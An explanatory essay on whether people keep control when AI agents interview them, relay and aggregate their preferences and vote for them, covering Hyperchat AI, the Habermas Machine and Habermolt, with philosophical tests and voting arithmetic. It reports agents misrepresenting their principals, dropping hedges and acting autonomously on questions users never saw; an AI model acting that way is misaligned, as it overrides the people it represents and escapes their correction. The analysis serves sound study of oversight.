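# Human control over AI systems that aggregate and forward people's preferences

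## How AI agents collect, combine and pass on what people want

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take steps by itself, such as searching the web, sending messages or operating other software. In the last few years, researchers and companies have begun to use agents as intermediaries between people and group decisions. Some agents interview people about their views. Others carry remarks from one discussion to another, draft joint statements, or take part in votes and negotiations for people who are busy elsewhere.

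An AI representative is an agent that acts for one particular person, called its principal. Lawyers and economists use that word for anyone who has someone else act for them. The agent works out what its principal wants from stored text or data called a preference record. Relay means passing a person's preference on to another agent or system, usually in new words. Aggregation means combining many people's stated preferences into one output by a rule, such as a vote count or a ranking method.

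The main reason to build these systems is that far more decisions affect people than they have the attention to follow. Talking each one through with everyone concerned only works in small groups. *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for a productive live conversation at about eight people. Wide consultation can succeed, but it is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates rewrote the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, a widely praised effort that took 20 years.

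Groups usually choose someone to decide on everyone's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "legitimacy gap", because people no longer make the decisions themselves. Delegation also concentrates power. A delegate who speaks for fifty thousand people holds their combined power, and each of them has very little influence over how the delegate uses it. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public studies a question and makes recommendations, narrow the gap, but they are expensive and include very few people. Software costs little to copy, so in principle everyone could have their own software delegate.

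### One preference, six stages

In an invented example, a town is considering whether to close a shopping street to cars. One resident would probably support closing it at weekends, as long as a car can still drop her mother, who has trouble walking, at the pharmacy door. Her view contains a position, a hedge and a condition. If an agent handles it, her view passes through six stages: interview, preference record, relay to other agents, aggregation, action and report back.

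The interview can miss the condition because no question brings it up. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and a second model tried to predict their answers from the interviews. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the most common answer. Another model audited the errors, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives, so the predictor had rarely overlooked relevant evidence that the interview had drawn out.

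Forty-six people is a small sample, and moral dilemmas are a hard test. Earlier work cited by Su and colleagues found that agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers fairly well. Both results can be true if interviews capture general attitudes better than the trade-offs a person will make. An interviewer might learn that the resident cares about her family and likes quiet streets but still be unable to predict how she would vote.

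Asking people directly what they want has limits too. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with their later ratings of 29,347 responses. The stated priorities were a weak guide to which concrete features people rewarded. Specific requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

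Next, the agent has to decide what to write down. It can leave out the condition about the pharmacy, or reduce it to something like "values accessibility", which is true of the resident but too general to help with a decision about her street. It can also add things she never said. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either. One came from their own questionnaire answers and the other from a model's reading of their chats. Three quarters thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and a quarter preferred the model's. Mistakes at this stage matter more than most because an agent that keeps one record for all purposes will carry them into every later decision.

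In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a game of telephone in which each model received a text and shared "the important parts" with the next, for 100 passes. On average, about nine of the 26 details in a short news story survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 passes. Place names lasted, but hedges and quotations were among the first things to go. A text that set out three views on data privacy retained an average of 0.91 of them. Expressed confidence drifted towards a middle level, as cautious texts became firmer and emphatic ones softer. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that even a single rewrite can change how certain a statement sounds.

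Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got a very different result with a different instruction. Each model had to reissue a complete brief of twelve facts, and after six passes a strong model still had at least 97% of them in every message format tested. A small model kept between 61% and 82%. Text therefore need not decay as it moves between agents. Much depends on the model and on whether its instructions leave it to judge what is important, since that kind of judgement can drop a "probably". Zeng's facts were names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, so the resident's condition might well survive a careful relay, but the test does not show whether her hedge would. Careful relay also preserves errors. When Zeng planted a wrong name halfway along the chain, it was still there at the end in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

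The system then has to combine the resident's view with everyone else's. A counting rule needs all the views in the same form, so her conditional support may become third place in a ranking. A written summary can keep the condition, but the model has to choose whose points to include. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written on ten public questions, using an automatic judge trained on 3,600 human assessments. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions, and the order in which the model received the opinions affected the results. Even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which argues for the technology, lists collapse into "false consensus" among the problems researchers still have to solve.

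A statement is then issued, a vote cast or an offer accepted in the resident's name. If her agent does this without asking her at the time, which is called autonomous participation, she misses the point at which she would have noticed that the final wording has no exception for drop-offs. The agent also makes choices for her, such as whether to take part at all and which of the available options is close enough. Autonomous participation is part of the design of Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users, and of the AI delegates that vote for shareholders and holders of crypto tokens. Su and colleagues advise against autonomous participation for value-laden choices unless the agent checks back first.

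The last step, if there is one, is reporting back to the person. Someone who didn't have time to make the decision won't read a full log of it, so the agent or platform has to choose what to include. The report is also a poor way to find out what was lost earlier. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model rewrite the text at the end of each chain for a human reader, the rewrite recovered almost none of the lost information. Readers still rated the transmitted texts as more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer of the facts. If the resident received a polished account of how her agent represented her, she would have little reason to check it.

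### Mediation, delegation and simulation

These systems differ in how involved people are. In mediation, people are present, and software carries or merges their views. In delegation, an agent acts for an absent person who supplied its information and can inspect and correct what it did. In simulation, a model stands in for people who have no say over it. For example, a researcher might build "digital twins" of a thousand voters to test a policy, and the voters might never know.

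Low and colleagues present delegation as the way to combine the scale of simulation with the chance for correction that mediation gives people. Mediation requires people to read, write and come back, so only those with the time can take part. Simulation removes that limit, but it also removes any way for the people modelled to object. Whether delegation achieves both aims depends on people using their power to correct their agents. A principal who never looks at what her agent does is in much the same position as a simulated voter, except that the agent's words count as hers.

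Two mediation systems show how much the software decides even when people are there to speak for themselves, which ought to make mediation the easiest case for human control.

### Hyperchat AI

Hyperchat AI, a product of the Californian company Unanimous AI, lets a large crowd hold something like a single conversation. It splits the crowd into rooms of about four to seven people and puts an agent, called a conversational surrogate, in each. The surrogate follows the discussion in its room and sends the main points to the surrogates in other rooms. It also voices the points it receives, as though it were another member of the group. A central program tracks which arguments the people in each room have heard and selects new ones for them, favouring those that most challenge the room's prevailing opinion.

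In its 2025 description, the company stresses that surrogates add no opinions or information of their own. The software still has a good deal of influence, because the surrogates adjust wording and emphasis to convey how strongly people in other rooms feel, and the central program selects which remarks to pass on. It is less likely to pass on a point that the other rooms already agree with.

Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, tested the system on professional basketball. Over twelve weeks, groups of 25 to 30 paid fans, split into five or six rooms, discussed 56 games for about five minutes each. They were forecasting against the spread, the points margin that bookmakers set to make a bet on either team roughly even. No vote settled the forecast. A language model read each person's messages and estimated how far that person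 supported each of four options: either team, with a stake of 10 or 20 points. The system then calculated

x̄ = −2w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄

where the w's are the group's average shares of support, running from a high stake on the first team to a high stake on the second. A negative result meant a forecast for the first team and a positive one for the second. Anything between −0.08 and +0.08 counted as a toss-up.

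Six games were toss-ups. Of the other 50, the groups got 31 right, or 62%. Coin-tossing would do at least that well about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. The 43 people who had forecast at least a dozen games averaged 52% in the predictions they made alone beforehand. The paper also reports 68% after dropping the 12 games with the least conversation, but it does not say that this cut-off was set in advance. The company's earlier baseball study, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task*, also has a higher figure for a subset of its games. Accuracy was 78% on 27 "high confidence" games and 41% on the other 32, or about 58% overall.

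Three of the basketball study's four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes the product they tested. They measured how accurate the group's forecasts were, but not how much control participants had. A forecast can be checked against the result of the game, but there is no such result to check when a group decides whether to close a street. A study of that kind of decision would need to test whether the model's estimate of each person's support matched what that person would have marked on a ballot, and whether people recognised their own arguments after the surrogates had reworded them. The basketball study reports neither. Participants did watch a live graph of the group's support and could object to it in the chat, which gave them some means of correcting the group's total, but not the model's reading of their own messages.

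The company has also built agents that add material of their own. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, put a "scout" that searches the web unprompted into groups of four or five baseball fans. The scout wrote 18% of the messages in those groups. Error fell by 25% when the groups predicted winners, but there was no measurable effect when they predicted total runs. In one discussion, the scout's note on a pitcher's recent form moved a sceptical group some way towards his team. This is welcome in a forecast, but when the question is what a group wants, part of the answer would not have come from its members. The 2025 design keeps scouts and surrogates separate so that people can tell which remarks began with a human.

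### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is for people who disagree, unlike forecasting groups, whose members share a goal. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding by talking. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

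A round took groups of up to five people about 15 minutes. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model, the reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, an election rule that compares options in pairs and uses the strength of chains of wins to settle any circular result. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft revised versions. They ranked the revisions too, then chose between the first winner and the top revision.

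According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, the opposite of the bias found in ordinary AI summaries. So a mediator's treatment of minorities depends heavily on how its designers build it.

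People see the AI's drafts only after a simulated election based on a model's predictions of their votes. If the model misjudges a resident's preferences, the draft she would have backed may never reach her, and she can vote only on the drafts that remain. In a 2026 assessment, Tessler and several others from the original team doubt that any model will ever predict preferences perfectly. They warn that errors may fall hardest on people who express themselves in non-standard English or who differ from those in the training data. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

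With 1,000 opinions, it is already hard to tell whether the statement drawn from them rests on opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues propose working upwards from small tables to clusters of tables, so that people can inspect the statement at each level, but they leave testing this to future research. The machine also depends on people being sincere, and someone who learns how it responds could misstate an opinion to pull the result their way. Tessler and colleagues do not say who should train and run such a system.

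Some critics object on philosophical grounds to the aim of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Volpe argues that Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that a machine that searches for the most agreeable wording may work against people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply in effect that the output is only a proposal, which participants may criticise or reject, and that it can equally set out where a group disagrees.

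That reply relies on the participants being present to read the statement and refuse it if they disagree. With delegation they are absent, but their wishes are still collected in an interview that may have left out the relevant question, then recorded, reworded and counted. Does a person whose wishes start this process control its outcome?

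## What being in control would require

A person can cause an outcome without controlling it. Someone who drops a lit match causes the fire that follows but may have no control over it. Similarly, the resident's interview may set off everything her agent later says and does without giving her any say in the outcome. Philosophers of technology, political theorists and computer scientists have each worked out part of what control would mean for her.

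### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013 to call for limits on these weapons. According to *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026), the group only briefly indicated what such control involves. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

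Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an influential account of what human control requires. They argue that being "in the loop", or involved somewhere in the process, isn't enough. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to control anything. They therefore set two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

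Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A system can give right answers without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, if the resident's agent supported closing the street because people of her age in her postcode usually do, it might cast the vote she would have cast, but it would still cast that vote after she had changed her mind.

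Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. AI representatives could easily produce the same split. The company's engineers may know how often the agent misreads people but never have to explain a street closure to anyone, while the resident has to answer to her neighbours and doesn't know how the agent works.

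The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Designers, lawmakers and operators are all candidates, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the two conditions need to hold only for some of the people involved. A consultation platform that responded perfectly to its owner and ignored its users might therefore meet both conditions, unless someone first established that the users' reasons were the relevant ones. For an AI representative, the relevant reasons have to be those of the person it represents.

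### Which of her reasons?

Some of a person's reasons for an action are closer to it than others. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, use the example of a car that steers right. The driver's near reason is that she wants to leave the motorway, but she also has more distant reasons, such as wanting to get home, sleep well and do her job properly the next day. A system can respond perfectly to the near reasons and still fail to respond to the distant ones.

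Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine this happening with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but could not have seen it in any single refusal. Similarly, the resident's agent could vote for the street closure she supports and then, over a year of small decisions about parking, bus stops and deliveries, leave her mother unable to reach the pharmacy.

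Philosophers also disagree about whether a system should respond to the reasons that move its principal or the reasons that ought to. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it. If the day is going to be dry, she has no good reason, or normative reason, to do so. Veluwenkamp (2022), who drew attention to the problem in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that control requires a system to respond to normative reasons. He points to drug addicts, whose behaviour responds very well to their cravings. Theories that tie responsibility to control don't count them as in control, because they can't act on their good reasons to stop.

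In 2026, Baum and colleagues sided with Veluwenkamp, while Wood gave a counterexample. A man's smart thermostat cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. The man has a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. Wood says the man still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten his colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly allow that a weapon can track the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack.

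Wood's view is more convincing for votes. If good reasons were the same for everyone, a hundred agents that followed them would cast identical votes, and holding the vote would be pointless. Veluwenkamp raises the related objection that if a system tracks reasons everyone shares, this can't show whose reasons it is tracking. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles give them reasons of their own, as being a daughter gives the resident a reason to care about the pharmacy. That helps, but a neighbour who also had an elderly mother would still be entitled to vote the other way.

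An agent that follows a person's wishes can also fail her. Suppose she opposes a road closure only because she thinks ambulances couldn't get through, but the plan lets them through. If her agent votes against the closure, it follows her stated wish and defeats her purpose. If it votes in favour, it relies on a guess about what she would think if she knew the facts. The natural compromise is to aim for what she would want if she considered the question. But nobody can observe that without asking her, so this leaves a great deal to the judgement of the agent and the company that built it.

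### What representatives owe the people they represent

Political theorists were debating the same problem long before AI agents existed. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) discusses whether a representative should do what the people who sent her want (the mandate view) or use the judgement they chose her for (the independence view). Pitkin thought that representation needs some of each. A representative has to act in people's interests and be responsive to their wishes, and if she goes against those wishes, she must give them a good explanation. By this standard, an agent in the ambulance case could depart from the resident's stated view only if it told her and explained why, preferably while she could still overrule it.

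Pitkin also criticised two simpler accounts, which define a representative as someone whom others have authorised in advance to act for them, or as someone who has to answer to them afterwards. Both leave out how the representative behaves in between. By these standards, an agent would represent the resident because she once clicked "accept", or because she can delete her account if she is unhappy, even if it never said anything she would recognise as her view. An agent also has no career or reputation to lose, so the people who build and run it must answer for what it does.

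Whether a group controls its decision depends on more than each person's relationship with her agent. Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single principal and leave out agents that negotiate jointly. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit asks what it would take for a people to control its government. He distinguishes control from influence. A person has influence if she makes a difference to the result, but control requires that difference to be in a direction she wants.

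Pettit holds that popular control has to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. It is individualised if each person has an equal share in it. It is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. It is efficacious if it is strong enough that people who lose a decision can reasonably attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to someone else's will being in charge. A platform that gave every user an excellent agent would still fail to make their control unconditioned if its owner could rewrite all the agents' instructions overnight, because that control would last only as long as the owner chose to leave the instructions alone.

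### A mathematical definition

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its effect on the group. They considered requiring an agent to produce the same words as the person, but found this both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because some differences in wording have no effect on the decision. It is too weak because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. They therefore compare the outcomes that the group reaches with the real people and with their agents:

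gap(π\*, π̃) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π\*], E[Q(ω) | π̃] )

Here π\* is how the real participants behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them. Q(ω) is the value of outcome ω to the participants, E is its average over chance, and L measures the difference between the averages under π\* and π̃. The maximum is the worst case among the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. When the gap is zero, the agents are perfect representatives, because they lead the group to outcomes worth as much, on average, as those the people would have reached themselves.

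They tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which 2,290 British participants had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. The agents replaced people only at the step where participants criticised a draft statement. One participant had written that a wealth tax should be mandatory, but that a severe one would drive rich people away. A small trained model replaced this with a remark that the draft captured the issue well. A larger one kept the concern about rich people leaving. With trained agents, the final statements scored about as well as the originals, but another model scored them, without input from the participants.

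Untrained agents lowered these scores significantly, even when they replaced only one person. Jarrett and colleagues also had a larger model compare the final statements with the originals, and this comparison was less sensitive to a single replacement. When the worst agent replaced one person's criticism, it came within 13 percentage points of the best possible result, compared with 30 points when agents replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mediating software, which tended to disregard unusual criticisms. That tendency points to a limit of their definition as an account of control. If a procedure ignores what someone says, any agent that replaces her leads the group to the same result and so counts as a perfect representative, even though she had no effect on that result herself. Jarrett and colleagues present their agents as a tool for simulating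 decisions, and say they are not advocating them as substitutes for human accountability.

### Six tests

None of these accounts covers the whole path from an interview to a group decision. The six tests below combine ideas from several sources, and no single source proposes all six.

| Test | What it asks | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Has the principal permitted the agent to act on this kind of matter, within stated limits? | Pitkin |
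| Fidelity | How closely does what the agent says or does match what the principal would say or do on considering the question? | Pitkin; Jarrett and colleagues |
| Influence | Would a change in what the principal wants change what the agent does, and could it change the outcome? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracking); Pettit |
| Correction | Can the principal notice and change what was recorded or done in her name, with effect on the outcome? | Cao |
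| Answerability | Does an identifiable person or body understand the system, and must they answer for what it does? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing); Pitkin |
| Power over the rules | Can the people represented change how the platform interviews them, combines their views and sets defaults? | Pettit |

The test of correction draws on *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026), which is about artists who work with AI. An artist can reject one image after another and still get the same default style. Cao argues that rejecting an output gives her control only if it changes what the system does next and she can also take the work in a direction the system never offered. By this test, the resident doesn't correct the vote by editing her preference record a week later. Choosing between "close the street" and "keep it open" also gives her little control if she wants an exception for drop-offs.

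Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes answerability, or being the right person to explain a decision, from being the right person to punish for it. Baum and colleagues think a principal can owe an explanation even if she has done nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions before the agent acted. The provider can owe one as well, and its duty doesn't reduce hers. Holding the principal answerable makes sense for a research leader who writes detailed instructions for her own agent, but it is harder on someone who answered a platform's questions and had no way to set limits.

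The tests can also conflict. A group can't easily reach a bargain if everyone is free to revise their position until the last minute, so giving each person more room for correction may reduce the influence they have together. Failing a test isn't always serious, since few people would insist on power over the rules of a poll about where to have lunch.

### Prediction, satisfaction and consent

An agent can be accurate, keep its user content or have her signed approval without being under her control. Suppose an agent always votes exactly as its user would, and would change her vote if her wishes changed, but she can't switch it off. She has no way to withdraw her permission, or to take over if the agent starts to go wrong. Pettit has compared such cases to that of a slave who can do as he likes only as long as his master stays kind.

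How long the principal is bound matters. Wood says that even if a thermostat's owner could change its settings only in the early morning, it would still be under his control during the day. Voters usually can't take back a postal ballot either, and people don't think this deprives them of their vote. An agent that acts once, on a question its principal has seen, is like the ballot, but an agent with no end date will act on questions she never had in mind when she agreed.

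Real agents also predict from people's past preferences. As Cao puts it, a system may know that someone used to like blue without knowing why she has reason to use it in this work. Cao describes a loop in which a system offers people things similar to what they liked before, they accept, and the system takes this as evidence for offering more of the same. This loop could make an agent's predictions more accurate because its principal has stopped forming new views.

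The resident may control her agent even if she has never used her power to veto what it does. Pettit calls one version of this "virtual control" and compares it to a rider who lets the reins hang slack because the horse is already going the right way. The rider is still in control if she would notice a wrong turn and could pull the horse back. A rider who has fallen asleep also leaves the reins slack, but she wouldn't notice a wrong turn. Users of Habermolt rarely correct their agents, which alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention and approve of what their agents do.

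A good test of control would be to plant some errors, with users' permission, and see how many they catch in time to change the result. This would be better than asking users whether they are satisfied, since a polished report can satisfy someone whose agent has misrepresented her. If users catch nearly all the errors, their veto gives them control even when they don't use it, but if they catch almost none, it gives them very little control and is only evidence that they consented.

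Finally, an official might have to decide on a policy after thousands of people have responded to a public consultation. A language model sorts the responses into themes and summarises them, and the official reads the summary, approves it and makes the decision. The blogger benjosaur, who builds tools in government, has to make sure that officials don't delegate decisions to AI. This official formally makes the decision herself, but choosing the most important themes is already a judgement about what matters. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur argues that this choice limits which final decisions will look reasonable. If the model leaves out a point about drop-offs at the pharmacy, the official can't weigh it, however carefully she reads the summary.

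Human staff would also have had to leave things out, and two teams might have produced different summaries. benjosaur notes that one different decision therefore wouldn't prove that people had lost control. The evidence would have to come from comparing the range of results across many decisions, with and without the model. The official could also read a random sample of the original responses, which would give her a chance of noticing what the summary had missed. That would improve her control but do little for the people who responded, who agreed to be consulted and may never learn how the model classified what they wrote.

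### A hundred residents

A hypothetical example shows why fidelity has to be measured for a whole group as well as for each person. A hundred residents vote through their agents on a measure that needs more than 50 votes to pass. If they voted in person, 52 would vote for it and 48 against.

Suppose that each agent has a 10% chance of reporting the opposite of what its principal wants. On average, 5.2 supporters are recorded as opponents and 4.8 opponents as supporters. The expected number of votes in favour is

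52 × 0.9 + 48 × 0.1 = 51.6

so the errors nearly cancel out. The actual number will vary around this average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the measure passes about 64% of the time. The majority would have won for certain in person, so it has lost something, but the odds remain on its side.

If agents instead misreport one supporter in ten and make no mistakes about opponents, only about five agents are wrong, compared with ten before. But the expected number of votes in favour is 52 × 0.9 = 46.8, and if each supporter's agent errs independently, the measure passes only about 3% of the time. The result is far worse with half as many errors because the direction of the errors matters more than their rate.

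The contrast is sharper in larger groups. In a town of 100,000 people with the same split, random errors of 10% on both sides would leave about 51,600 votes in favour, give or take a hundred or so, and the majority would be practically certain to win. Errors in one direction don't cancel out. If agents misreported just 4% of supporters and no opponents, the majority would lose. The random case also assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, in which case having many of them offers less protection.

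An agent's errors could all run in one direction. Many supporters of a closure might say "yes, if there is an exception for drop-offs", while most opponents simply say "no". An agent that treated every conditional yes as a no would be wrong only about supporters. People who checked their own agents in a household energy study did find errors that ran in one direction. Pettit's idea of bad luck helps to judge such cases. A supporter who loses because of random errors has been unlucky, but if she loses because the company chose to count conditional answers as opposition, somebody else's decision has determined the result, even if nobody meant it to.

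A report that the agents were "95% accurate" would not show whether the group is in control. Finding that out requires separate error rates for supporters and opponents, compared with the size of the majority.

### Would faithful agents be enough?

The most attractive argument for delegation is that if each agent faithfully represents its principal, people keep the control they would have had in person. This argument relies on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

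*There is something that each absent person would say or do if she considered the question.* This is often true, especially of routine matters, but people also form their views by talking to others. Groups that used the Habermas Machine ended less divided than they began, so some participants came to hold views that nobody could have recorded at the start. Kozlovski adds that a person's reasons may not determine a single best option even after she weighs them all. The resident may value a quiet street and easy access to the pharmacy without a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. In that case, an agent that votes for her decides the question rather than reporting an answer she already had.

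*An agent can say or do that thing.* In Su and colleagues' study, interviews hardly improved a model's predictions of how people would settle everyday dilemmas. Better models and longer records may make such predictions much more accurate. Checking them is a more basic problem, because the only way to be sure what someone would say is to ask her, which the agent is meant to make unnecessary. Platforms can ask a sample of people about a sample of decisions, but as the case of the hundred residents shows, the sample has to be large enough to detect small errors that favour one side.

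An agent can vote as a person would without her wishes determining its vote. Similarly, a program that recognised wolves by the snow in the photos gave answers that matched the animals without depending on them. A defender of delegation can respond by requiring the agent to change its vote whenever she would change hers. That is reasonable, but it means that matching her past decisions is no longer enough. Someone has to test what the agent does when her wishes change, and she still needs a way to stop it.

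*If each person's wishes determine what her own agent does, the people together have as much control as they would have had in person.* This is the weakest premise, because it can be false even if every agent is perfect. At a town meeting, the resident could object to the question, propose a closure at weekends only, win over her neighbours or walk out. Her agent can do only what the platform allows. The platform's owner decides which options exist and how the software combines the answers, and a more faithful agent wouldn't give her any power over those rules.

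Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply that most residents would never have gone to the meeting. The people who do attend are rarely a random sample of the town, and an agent that is wrong one time in ten may serve a resident better than having no representation. But the comparison depends on which way the agents err. Eleven residents picked at random and voting in person would pass the measure a little over half the time, while the hundred agents that misreport one supporter in ten would pass it about 3% of the time.

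## Habermolt, where agents deliberate for absent users

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, software engineers, built the Habermolt website in Cape Town during a 2026 research fellowship on cooperative AI. Its agents discuss political, social and ethical questions, such as whether to ban social media for children under 15 and whether democracy was a mistake. Groups can also open private discussions. In their launch post, Low and colleagues suggest using one to choose where to go for dinner.

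Low and Duys took the idea of a joint statement from the Habermas Machine. People who used that system ranked and criticised the drafts themselves, whereas Habermolt's agents write and rank the drafts while their users are away.

### From interview to joint statement

A new user begins by chatting with an agent. According to the instructions Low and colleagues published, the agent is meant to be natural, ask one question at a time and save what it learns about the person's values. It saves this in a single free-text document, called its memory, and uses it in every discussion. The agent decides what to save, but the user can read and edit the document. People can also connect an agent they run elsewhere with OpenClaw, a program for operating personal agents, and choose its language model.

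The interview can shape a person's view while recording it. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys (2026) give the example of a parent talking about the social media ban. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Even if the agent recorded her answer accurately, its choice of question would have determined which side it took on her behalf.

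An agent can join a discussion in two ways. The user can send it to a particular discussion, and it first interviews her about the topic. Or she can switch on a timer, called a heartbeat, and choose how often it goes off. Each time, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent her, and writes an opinion without asking her, though she may never have heard of the discussion. She has authorised the agent to participate autonomously in general, but it decides which subjects to address on her behalf.

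The opinion is two to four sentences long. The agent's instructions are to state the person's position first, then her strongest reason, and to leave out hedges and opposing arguments. If its memory gives no clear signal, it should say that it has no clear position. The developers wanted to stop the model from writing a balanced summary that could belong to anyone. But an agent that followed these instructions might well report the resident's hedged, conditional view of the street closure as plain support.

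Every agent can read all the opinions in a discussion. If an agent judges that an important position is missing, it can write a candidate statement of one to three sentences, which is supposed to express common ground. All the agents then rank the candidates, and an election rule picks the winner. Discussions have no rounds and stay open unless their creator closes them. Whenever someone adds a statement or edits an opinion, the platform recalculates the winner, so the "consensus" is whichever statement currently leads.

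A language model compares each action the user hasn't reviewed with her agent's memory and estimates how likely the action is to misrepresent her. Once a week, she receives an email that leads with the riskiest action and links to a page where she can edit the opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. This check can catch an agent that strays from its memory, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the memory itself. If the agent never wrote down the condition about the pharmacy, an opinion that omits it will look safe.

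### How the ranking rule picks a winner

Like the Habermas Machine, Habermolt uses the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. If one statement beats all the others head to head, it wins. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations that have adopted the method.

Sometimes no statement beats every other one. Suppose nine agents rank three statements. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, A, B; and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the wins form a cycle. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, while the chain from B back to A through C has a strength of 5. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A is therefore the winner.

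When a new statement is added, agents that ranked the earlier candidates haven't ranked it, so Habermolt puts it in the middle of each old ranking. This placement can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position.

In a constructed example, three agents rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A is winning. Two more agents arrive with a statement, D, and both rank D first, then A, then B. The platform inserts D in the middle of each of the five old rankings, so three become A, D, B and two become B, D, A. D now beats A by 4 to 3, with two votes from the new agents and two from the agents that had put B first. It also beats B by 5 to 2, so it wins even though none of the first five agents has judged it.

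Low and colleagues write that the Schulze method needs a complete ranking from every agent. Schulze's own description lets voters leave options out and counts these below everything they did rank. The middle position is therefore the platform's choice, and other choices give other results:

| What happens to D in the five old rankings | D against A | D against B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes in the middle (Habermolt) | 4–3 | 5–2 | D |
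| It counts as last (Schulze's convention) | 2–5 | 2–5 | A |
| The five agents sit out any comparison with D | 2–0 | 2–0 | D |

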